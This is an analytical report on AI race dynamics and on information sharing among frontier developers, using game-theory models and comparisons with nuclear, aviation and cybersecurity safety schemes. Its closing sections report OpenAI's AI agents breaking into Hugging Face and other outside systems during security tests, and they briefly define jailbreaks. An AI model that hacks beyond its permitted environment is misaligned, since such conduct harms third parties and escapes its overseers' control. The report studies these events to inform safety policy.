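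A dangerous flaw may also be common to rivals' products, so a warning about it helps rivals improve them. But a rival's accident could also harm the developer that stayed silent, and the oligopoly models leave out this reason to share. Suppose silence is worth 5 to A, as in the demand example, and an accident at B would cost A 50. A then does better by warning B if the warning lowers the chance of an accident by more than ten percentage points.

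### How the same data can police a cartel

Competition authorities distrust data sharing between rivals because it can help the rivals keep prices high. Clarke (1983) found that when firms compete on quantity, they almost never all want to share what they know about demand unless they can cooperate on strategy afterwards, which would make sharing a sign of collusion. Vives rejects that inference because firms in many other settings gain from sharing while still competing.

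A price agreement needs policing, since a member that secretly breaks it earns more than one that keeps it. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated this as a problem of information. If a rival has a 1% chance of learning about each secret discount, a firm that offers discounts to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being discovered, and one that offers them to 1,000 is almost certain to be. Stigler concluded that price agreements are easier to maintain when firms sell to many small buyers rather than a few large ones. By the same reasoning, a developer could hide a breach of a safety agreement more easily if only a few people had to know about it.

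*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that can't see one another's output and have to judge it from the market price. When the price falls below an agreed trigger, all of them raise their output for a fixed period and profits drop. No firm in the model ever cheats, and they all know that weak demand caused the fall. They have a price war anyway, because cheating would be profitable if low prices had no consequences.

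If developers agreed to slow down but could see only one another's public releases, they would face much the same difficulty. They couldn't tell whether a surprisingly strong release came from a clever idea or a broken promise. To deter broken promises, the others might have to speed up for a while after every such release, even if everyone had kept the agreement. Reliable figures on how much computing power each developer was using would prevent many of these false alarms. But a cartel could use figures on each firm's output in the same way.

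In one British case, a trade association gave tractor makers enough detail to identify most of one another's sales. The European Commission ruled against the exchange itself in 1992, saying that each company could manage with its own figures and industry totals. Making information public doesn't always solve the problem either. The OECD's *Information sharing in competition policy* (2026) describes how Denmark published the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to help buyers. Prices rose by 15–20% within a year. Researchers who studied the case thought publication had probably weakened competition, and Denmark later dropped the requirement.

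Vives ranks private talk about future plans and data on individual firms' prices and quantities as the most dangerous exchanges, and aggregate data as the least dangerous. The OECD is now more cautious about aggregate data, because newer theory suggests that firms can sometimes work out a rival's conduct from the total. It treats technical information about safety as generally low-risk, so sharing accident reports should cause little trouble. AI developers' training schedules and computing budgets, which an agreement on the pace of development would need most, are much closer to the plans and quantities that authorities worry about.

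### Computer security

Companies whose computers face the same attackers have an obvious reason to warn one another. *Sharing information on computer systems security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models this exchange. Each firm can reach a given level of security for less money because it learns from the others, so each spends less, and overall security may rise or fall. But a firm does better still by using the others' information without sharing its own. Without rewards for sharing or penalties for withholding, firms back out of the exchange and the industry invests too little in security.

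The United States tried to encourage sharing by reducing legal risks. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies may voluntarily exchange signs of a cyberattack with one another and with the government. The Act shields them from antitrust liability and some lawsuits, and exempts what they share from public disclosure laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the government also runs an automated exchange, in which a central server sends participants technical details such as the address of a malicious website. Most of these details come from government agencies.

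The history of this exchange looks a lot like the free riding in the model. Participation rose in 2019 and 2020, but the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found little improvement in the quality of the information (DHS OIG, 2022). An earlier DHS OIG review had attributed the poor quality partly to how few participants contributed anything, along with staff shortages and late technical standards. According to The Record, the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022.

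The number of indicators shared fell by 93% over the same two years. The inspector general, quoted in The Washington Times (2024), blamed one federal agency that had stopped contributing because of security concerns. So the drop shows how heavily everyone had been relying on a single supplier, and isn't evidence that companies suddenly changed their minds. In September 2025 the inspector general reported in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) that the agency running the exchange had no final plan for continuing it if the Act expired.

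The Act expired a few days later. Congress revived it on 12 November 2025, let it lapse again for several days after 30 January 2026, and then extended it to the end of September (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). Another temporary extension keeps it in force until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want it renewed until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Members of both parties support a long renewal, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, won't allow one without a provision on free speech.

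The lapses seem to have done little damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of security companies, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, although the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). His members may not be typical, because the alliance scores the intelligence they submit and requires a minimum amount from each, so a company can't remain a member if it only receives intelligence.

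### Nuclear power

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread their instruments and turned off the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. An engineer at the company that built the reactor warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake at full power could be much worse, but nobody passed the warning to other plants that used the design. On 28 March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake with the same kind of valve, and about half of the reactor core melted.

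Very little radiation escaped in the Three Mile Island accident, but the whole nuclear industry lost public support. The owner's other reactor on the site was undamaged but stayed shut for six years. Utilities realised that the least careful of them could ruin the others. By the end of 1979 they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

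INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant roughly every two years. Some of them work for other utilities, so they know what good practice looks like and take ideas home. They watch the staff work for about two weeks, then report to the company's chief executive. The plant gets a rating from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but has shown them at a yearly meeting of the chief executives. There, the head of a badly rated plant has to face peers who know that an accident at that plant would hurt their own companies. INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes and sends the lessons to all its members.

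Nuclear utilities have financial reasons to cooperate on safety, besides avoiding embarrassment. An insurer that they jointly own requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Under US federal law, if an accident at any reactor causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must help to pay, up to roughly $160 million for each reactor they own. Each owner therefore has a direct financial interest in how other companies run their plants.

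Peer pressure had limits at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then bluntly told the company's board that its managers were failing, and its two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO drew much of its authority from the regulator's backing.

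Safety improved a great deal in INPO's first two decades. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, but by around 2000 it usually went a year without one. Reactors also produced about 90% of their maximum output, up from less than 60%. It's hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The regulator tightened its own rules after 1979, some of the worst plants closed, and every utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed. Sharing lessons after Three Mile Island did at least fix the exact failure that had led to the accident, and the insurance terms make it plausible that poor ratings changed behaviour.

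Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the reputation of the whole AI industry. He proposes requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes in a way that encourages them to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects no such insurer to appear unless governments intervene.

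### Aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and chart. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way to warn TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 by inviting pilots to report their mistakes. Few pilots trusted the programme, because the FAA could take away their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA's analysts read each one and sometimes telephone the sender with questions. They then remove the names, return the slip that identifies the sender, and put the rest in a public database. If they notice an urgent hazard,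 they alert the FAA and others who can fix it.

Senders also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it won't fine a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days or suspend the pilot's licence. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must have had no other proven violation in the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The programme received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now receives around 100,000 a year, for a total of more than two million.

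Those figures show that people trust the programme, but not how often things go wrong, since nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported. Reports also help only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The FAA already had the data in which investigators found 15,214 cases since late 2021 of a helicopter and an airliner coming within one nautical mile of each other near the airport.

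NASA's programme collects reports from individuals, who don't compete with one another as airlines do. Airlines have pooled their own data since 2007 through MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. An airline can compare itself with the industry as a whole but can't look up a particular competitor's data, and the FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish anyone. The airlines that take part operate nearly all American commercial flights.

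### Why some schemes lasted

These schemes began because companies shared a fate, but that doesn't explain why some did better than others. Companies that defend against the same hackers also share a fate, yet most of those in the government's automated exchange contributed little information.

The difference is partly that pilots risk more by staying silent than companies do. Pilots who hide a mistake may still lose their licences if somebody else reports it, so immunity gives them a reason to report it first. A company that doesn't disclose an attempted attack usually risks nothing. The 2015 Act protects it from being worse off for sharing but doesn't make it better off, so it lacks what Olson's theory calls a selective incentive. INPO provides one through insurance, and the Cyber Threat Alliance through its minimum contribution. Legal protection for AI developers that report incidents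 would probably achieve more if developers were also penalised for concealing them.

Protection can fail even where it once worked. Between 2006 and 2008 several airlines, including Delta and American, suspended their in-house reporting schemes because pilots' unions and managers couldn't agree on when a report might lead to discipline. Confidentiality also leaves the public less informed. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the nuclear regulator to withhold INPO's safety reports from a campaign group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. The ruling protected the flow of reports, but people who live near a reactor still can't see its rating.

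The best evidence that the recipient matters is that pilots were reluctant to send the FAA the same kind of reports they soon sent to NASA. The oil industry is a more recent cautionary example. After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a safety institute modelled on INPO and independent of the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry. The industry instead set one up inside the American Petroleum Institute. AI developers already have a body for exchanging safety information, the Frontier Model Forum, but they fund and govern it themselves.

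AI developers have more to lose by sharing than any of these industries did. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers. INPO survived, however, when several states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that plants sold to independent companies afterwards became no less safe, and by some measures safer. Airlines compete fiercely, but they reveal nothing about next month's fares when they report a near miss, whereas an AI developer that reports that an unreleased model broke out of its test environment also shows rivals what the model can do.

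## Does knowing how far rivals have got make a race safer?

AI developers could tell one another how capable their internal models are. Several economists and other theorists have modelled how that knowledge would affect rivals in a dangerous race, and their results conflict. In the earliest model discussed here, teams that know one another's progress usually take more risks. In one of the newest, there are cases where two companies can both hold back only if each soon learns what the other has built. These results are deduced rather than observed in real races, so they depend a good deal on the models' assumptions.

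### A race with a single choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

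A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the teams' "enmity". If enmity is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With enmity at 1 and µ at 2, the model's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
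| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

With two teams, a team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning, and at these values cutting safety never leaves it better off. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. It chooses 25% safety if its capability is 0.5 and almost full safety if it is near 2. The winner is therefore reckless only when both teams are weak, and the chance that both are below 1 is 25%.

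When the teams know everything, the leader's safety depends on the gap between them. If the leader has a capability of 1.9 and its rival has 1.5, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.4, because the rival could match its score only by cutting its own safety to zero, which would guarantee a disaster. If the gap is only 0.1, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. Close races are dangerous even between strong teams, and they are common, since there is a 75% chance that the two capabilities are within 1 of each other.

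The case in which teams know nothing is always at least as safe as the others, but it describes today's developers poorly because they constantly test their own models. The useful comparison for them is between knowing only their own capability and knowing everyone's, and knowing everyone's can be safer. With enmity and µ both at 0.5, two teams have a 78% risk of disaster if each knows only its own capability and 67% if they know each other's. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest more sharing when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking, and more secrecy otherwise.

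### How much a small lead is worth

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology. A state that leads by *d*, after subtracting what it spends on safety, wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 99% chance if *m* is 10.

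Revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less if they learn they are far apart, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has room to be careful, but they cut safety to get ahead if they learn they are close. In the main numerical example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6, and less dangerous when *m* is lower.

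The switch happens because decisiveness strongly affects how states behave in a race they know is close. If a small advantage nearly guarantees victory, both states sacrifice safety to get it. As luck becomes more important, sacrificing safety improves their chances less, and both quickly become more careful. A state that doesn't know how far its rival has got changes its behaviour more slowly, because it has to allow for many possible gaps, most of them too wide for a little more luck to matter.

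Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate the dangers of openness with the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, which showed the United States that it faced a close rival and led it to speed up its own satellite programme. They illustrate the dangers of secrecy with the missile race of the same years. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 long-range missiles, compared with its own 40.

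Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this build-up, but their own figures make that doubtful. The United States went from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965, so nearly all the increase came after it learned the truth. Fear of being behind can hardly explain why the build-up continued, though it may explain how it began.

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. If rivals can match any new model within a few months, a small lead matters little, and developers could probably compare their progress safely. But a developer that expects a small lead in automated research to grow until nobody can catch up will behave as though *m* is very high, even if it is wrong. The paper warns that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the danger in this way.

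In both models, competitors choose their level of safety once and never respond to what the others do. This simplification matters a great deal for agreements. Emery-Xu and his co-authors acknowledge that information could play a different role if states could make agreements and adjust to each other's behaviour.

### When each company can respond

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can at any time choose a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research and institutions advance at their own fixed speed. There is no danger while the safeguards can handle the more capable company's models. Once the safeguards can't handle them, a disaster may strike at any moment and end both companies' profits for good.

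Five numbers determine what the companies do. The values here come from one of the paper's examples, except that the hazard stays constant once the models have advanced beyond the safeguards.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α | How fast a company's own progress raises its profits | 2 |
| β | How fast its rival's progress lowers them | 1 |
| *r* | How fast future profits lose value because they come later | 3 |
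| *g* | How fast safety advances | 0.5 |
| λ | The rate at which disaster strikes when models are ahead of safety | varies |

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models advance so that safeguards can keep up. In this model, both companies pace by developing at speed *g*. Their profits then grow at *g*(α − β), which is 0.5, and they discount future profits at a rate of 3, so a profit stream that starts at one dollar per unit of time is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4 dollars. If both race, profits grow twice as fast, at 1, but the hazard λ adds to the discount rate, so a stream that starts at the same level is worth 1/(2 + λ). Both companies therefore do better racing together when λ is below 0.5 and pacing together when it is above 0.5.

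A company's choice also depends on whether its rival slows down too. Slowing from 1 to *g* costs a company (1 − *g*)α in profit growth, which is 1 with these values. If the rival also slows, it takes less of the company's business, so the company regains (1 − *g*)β, or 0.5, and the net cost falls to 0.5. These two costs, 0.5 and 1, are the boundaries between three regions.

If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), here 0.5, avoiding the danger isn't worthwhile for the companies even if they act together, and permanent pacing can't last. If λ is between 0.5 and (1 − *g*)α, here 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria, meaning that neither company would gain by changing its behaviour alone. If λ is above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but always racing is not, because a company in the lead would gain by dropping to the safe speed for a while, even if its rival never slowed down.

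In the middle region, whether the companies race or pace depends on what each expects of the other, because their technology, profits and dangers are the same either way. Suppose λ is 0.9 and one company is slightly ahead, with its models just at the limit of what is safe. If it slows to the safe speed, its rival needs 0.2 units of time to catch up. Slowing down is worth about 0.370 to the leader if the rival then paces alongside it, and 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. Racing from the start is worth 0.345. So the leader should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to pace too, and race otherwise.

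This is a stag hunt with a fairly low bar, so reassurance could be enough. Below the lower boundary it would achieve nothing.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because companies give up less by waiting for it. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4.

The hazards needed to deter racing are very high by ordinary standards. Suppose that racing instead of pacing would add 40 percentage points to a developer's annual profit growth, and that a rival's racing would take away half of this. By the same formulas, pacing would be possible only if racing carried at least an 18% annual chance of disaster, and racing would be ruled out only above 33%. Two well-informed companies could therefore race at a 10% annual risk of disaster, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about the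 harm to society would find it easier to pace.

### How long a developer can hide its progress

The analysis so far assumes that each company can always see the other's capability. In practice, there is a deployment lag, *L*, between when a company builds a model and when rivals can observe it.

Suppose both companies have been pacing and one secretly starts to race. The other notices only when the cheater releases its first model built at racing speed, and its response takes another *L* to reach the market. During that time, the cheater's models compete with models built at pacing speed. After that both race, but the cheater keeps its lead.

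During the first period, the cheater's profits grow at α − β*g*, which is 1.5. Discounting and the hazard together reduce their value at 3 + λ, so on balance it shrinks at 1.5 + λ. At the end of the period, a fraction *x* = exp(−(1.5 + λ)*L*) is left, and from then on it shrinks at 2 + λ. Cheating is therefore worth

(1 − *x*)/(1.5 + λ) + *x*/(2 + λ).

Pacing survives if this is no more than 0.4, the value of continuing to pace. When λ is 0.7, cheating is worth (1 − *x*)/2.2 + *x*/2.7, which equals 0.4 when *x* is 0.648. Since *x* is also exp(−2.2*L*), the longest lag at which pacing survives is 0.434/2.2, or about 0.20. The same calculation for other hazards gives:

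| Hazard λ | Value if both race | Value of cheating if the rival never responds | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.526 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Any |

When λ is 1 or more, cheating is worth at most 0.4 even if the rival never finds out, because the extra profit doesn't make up for the danger. Pacing can therefore continue however long the lag is.

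These units of time are not years, so 0.20 does not mean about ten weeks. If they were years, a dollar of profit a year from now would be worth only 5 cents today, and two companies racing at a hazard of 0.7 would face a 50% chance of disaster every year. The pattern is more informative than the numbers. Even a brief period of secrecy ruins the arrangement when the hazard is near the lower boundary, and the tolerable lag grows without limit as the hazard approaches the upper boundary.

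Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest using an embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer, and give METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as an example. If such an evaluator promptly reported a developer's progress to its rivals, the lag would shrink towards zero. This would make pacing possible in more cases but wouldn't guarantee it, because it is an equilibrium for both companies to race at every lag. A company can't reduce the danger by slowing down if its rival will race whatever happens.

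The calculation may overstate the deterrent effect of punishment, because it assumes that the wronged company will race forever after it discovers the cheating. Barrett's objection to permanent punishments applies here too, and a cheater that expects to be forgiven could be tempted by even a shorter lag.

The model also rests on the assumption that a hidden AI system is harmless and useless until its release. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which reportedly involved an unreleased OpenAI system, shows that systems can be dangerous before release. They can also help with a developer's research, which would make secrecy more valuable than it appears in the table.

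### Why the models disagree

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team makes only one choice before the race ends. A team that learns its rival is close can't offer to slow down if the rival does, so it can use the knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a company can use the same knowledge to respond to cheating, and the prospect of that response can make cheating unprofitable.

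The models also differ in what the loser keeps. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model continue to earn profits after falling behind, so both have something to protect from disaster. When enmity is 1 in the earlier model, a losing team has nothing to protect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a race in which everyone shares the catastrophe but the winner gets nearly the whole prize. In that race, a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which competitors rush to deploy, even though they expect to lose by doing so. A competitor that holds back while its rival deploys gives up the prize and still faces the danger.

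Better information sometimes hurts, even when companies can watch each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company that stops can never start again, and each suspects the other might be a type that never stops. The companies could cooperate by stopping on an agreed date, or one could stop first and hope the other follows. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it also means a company loses less by ignoring the agreed date and waiting for proof that its rival has stopped.

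In a numerical example, two companies each think there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, one possible outcome is that they stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. If the delay is shorter than that, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm even though a large one would help, at least among companies that trust each other very little and can't resume after a pause.

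Frontier developers release new models often and can change their plans, so they face something closer to a continuing choice than a single one, at least for now. A company that expects automated research to settle the race within months is closer to making a single choice, and could cut its safety testing if it learned that a rival was just behind. Developers that want to compare progress therefore have good reason to start early and do it regularly.

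### Progress, methods and safety techniques

Knowing how capable a rival's model is differs from knowing how the rival built it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, analyses several kinds of openness separately. He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else, but expects openness about capabilities to have a "mixed effect".

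His main worry is that publishing source code and scientific methods would bring more developers close to the lead. Suppose a developer has a working system but needs another six months to make it controllable. With a comfortable lead it can take that time, but in a close race the delay may give the lead to somebody less careful. Publishing methods would narrow the gap, whereas publishing test scores mostly shows developers how wide it is.

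Openness about capabilities has benefits that the race models leave out. It would help governments and the public prepare, and it would improve forecasts of when control problems will become serious, which could attract more funding for solving them. Bostrom adds that it would help a government see when to take over a leading project. A developer that wants to stay independent might see this as a reason for secrecy.

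He also gives a reason to expect outsiders to help more with safety than with capability. Developers get frequent, objective feedback on whether a system works, but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily deceive themselves about safety.

An embedded evaluator could in principle tell rivals how far a developer has got without revealing its methods, as Fudenberg and Koh's argument requires. It wouldn't separate the two completely, because test scores also show rivals what is achievable.

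### More developers, governments and mistaken beliefs

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* covers only two companies. In its set-up, the danger depends on the most capable model anywhere, so a third company that raced would bring the danger back even if the other two paced perfectly. *Racing to Ruin* extends one result to larger groups. If everybody sees every stop immediately, any number of companies will stop by a certain point, because each knows the rest will see it stop and follow. This result doesn't cover delayed news, which is the harder and more realistic case.

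In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model competition between more than two companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. In their model, spreading the same total resources over more companies shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of disaster. They also find that above a critical market size, companies race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

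Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but governments care about more than profit. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states deciding whether to use a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. If the two states are only moderately hostile, the one behind holds back unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and his co-authors, a wider gap lowers the risk between mildly hostile states but raises it between bitter enemies. Learning that a rival is far ahead could therefore make one lagging state more cautious and another more willing to take risks.

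The two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model also agree on the size of the danger, but real developers don't. Suppose, with the values used above, that one company believes λ is 0.4 and the other believes it is 0.9. The first will race even if it can see everything its rival does and is sure the rival will pace. More information about capabilities would not change its decision, though good evidence that the hazard was higher might.

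## What do AI developers tell one another, and what do they keep back?

Frontier developers warn one another fairly readily about ways to attack or misuse their models. They are slower to disclose accidents, and they say little about what their unreleased models can do or what they plan to train next. Developers are generally less willing to share information the more its disclosure would hurt them.

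### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 all six agreed to share information about dangers specific to the most capable models. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information to be shared. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer tried to prevent. Threats are outsiders' attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or acting autonomously.

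Jailbreaks are easy for AI developers to share because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others, so every company gains by hearing about it early, and describing the trick reveals almost nothing about how anyone built their model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a sharing agreement that limits recipients to nine uses of the information, all tied to safety or security. A company that receives a set of jailbreaks may test its own safeguards against them or create training data that closes a known gap, but it may not use them to build a more capable product.

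Information about capabilities of concern matters most in a race, because it could include a warning that a new model has become dangerous. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It didn't mention any warning about an unreleased model.

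Outsiders can't tell how much the members share. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it hasn't published the agreement, the number of reports or each company's contribution. Confidentiality doesn't explain all of these omissions, since NASA publishes totals for pilots' reports without identifying anyone. Such figures would show whether all six companies contribute or most rely on one or two, as participants in the US government's exchange of cyberattack data did.

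SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, isn't a member of the Forum, and neither is any Chinese developer. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership, and in May it was still working on this. The law may be part of the difficulty. Meserole, the Forum's executive director, asked Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

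The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse:

| | When it happens | Who tells whom | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information sharing** | Continuously | Developers, researchers and governments tell one another | Learning and prevention |
| **Incident reporting** | After a specific event | A developer tells an authority, usually because the law requires it | Oversight |
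| **Incident response** | While the incident is going on | The developer's own teams work with whoever can help | Containing the damage and recovering |

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in an information exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. It favors handling near misses mostly through voluntary exchanges and requiring reports only for events that meet a precise threshold.

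Aviation supports part of this argument, because few pilots reported their mistakes until the reports went to an agency that couldn't punish them. But the Forum's members also stand to gain from narrow reporting laws, and developers outside the Forum learn nothing from a near miss that members discuss only among themselves. The nuclear industry's safety body also kept its ratings private, but it was backed by a regulator that could shut down a plant, and the Forum has no such backing.

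### Tests of one another's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models followed their instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions when they had to rely on memory, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too readily helped with simulated requests for things such as drugs and weapons. It judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved overall as its own models.

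Each company published findings favorable to its rival, which makes the results more believable. But the models were already on sale, so neither company learned much from the tests about the other's progress. The rivalry also continued. At about the same time, Anthropic accused OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, but still allowed access for safety testing.

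Both companies said they would like to do more such testing, but no second pair of reports seems to have followed. Developers seem to have been in closer contact since then. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs said in September 2026 that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. That would put the start after the July break-in at Hugging Face. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning a body to set safety standards without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027.

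### Who learned of the July break-in, and when

OpenAI found out from Hugging Face that its own models had broken into Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 July 2026. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). At that point, it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not whose model they used.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from a talk OpenAI gave in August. On 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI. Three days later OpenAI discovered an attack on its own systems, linked it to its security tests, and began cancelling stolen login credentials. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some of Hugging Face's own credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the breach. OpenAI realised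 only then that the breach and the attack were the same incident, and it announced this the next day.

*OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) counts the ten days from the weekend of the attack, but by OpenAI's own account, it didn't know about the attack for nearly all of that time. That makes OpenAI look more honest but less in control of its models. Hugging Face would therefore have heard perhaps a day sooner under a law requiring developers to report such break-ins promptly. Better monitoring inside OpenAI could have saved much more time, and so might paying more attention to its staff. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

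OpenAI then reported a software flaw to the company that made the software, and notified the owners of other services whose accounts its models had used. It also brought in a security firm and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. In its public statements, OpenAI doesn't mention privately warning rival developers. It may have done so through the Forum, where exchanges are confidential, but Anthropic began searching its own records only after the public announcement.

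At first the victim, Hugging Face, published more than the developer, OpenAI. Hugging Face's later report ran to 23 pages, while the update OpenAI published alongside it had seven bullet points (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had helped with the 23-page report.

Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own on 30 July, and Meta disclosed one soon afterwards. This looks more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, because it was easier for other companies to disclose incidents once OpenAI had. But by then journalists and security researchers were also asking every developer the same question, so silence had become riskier.

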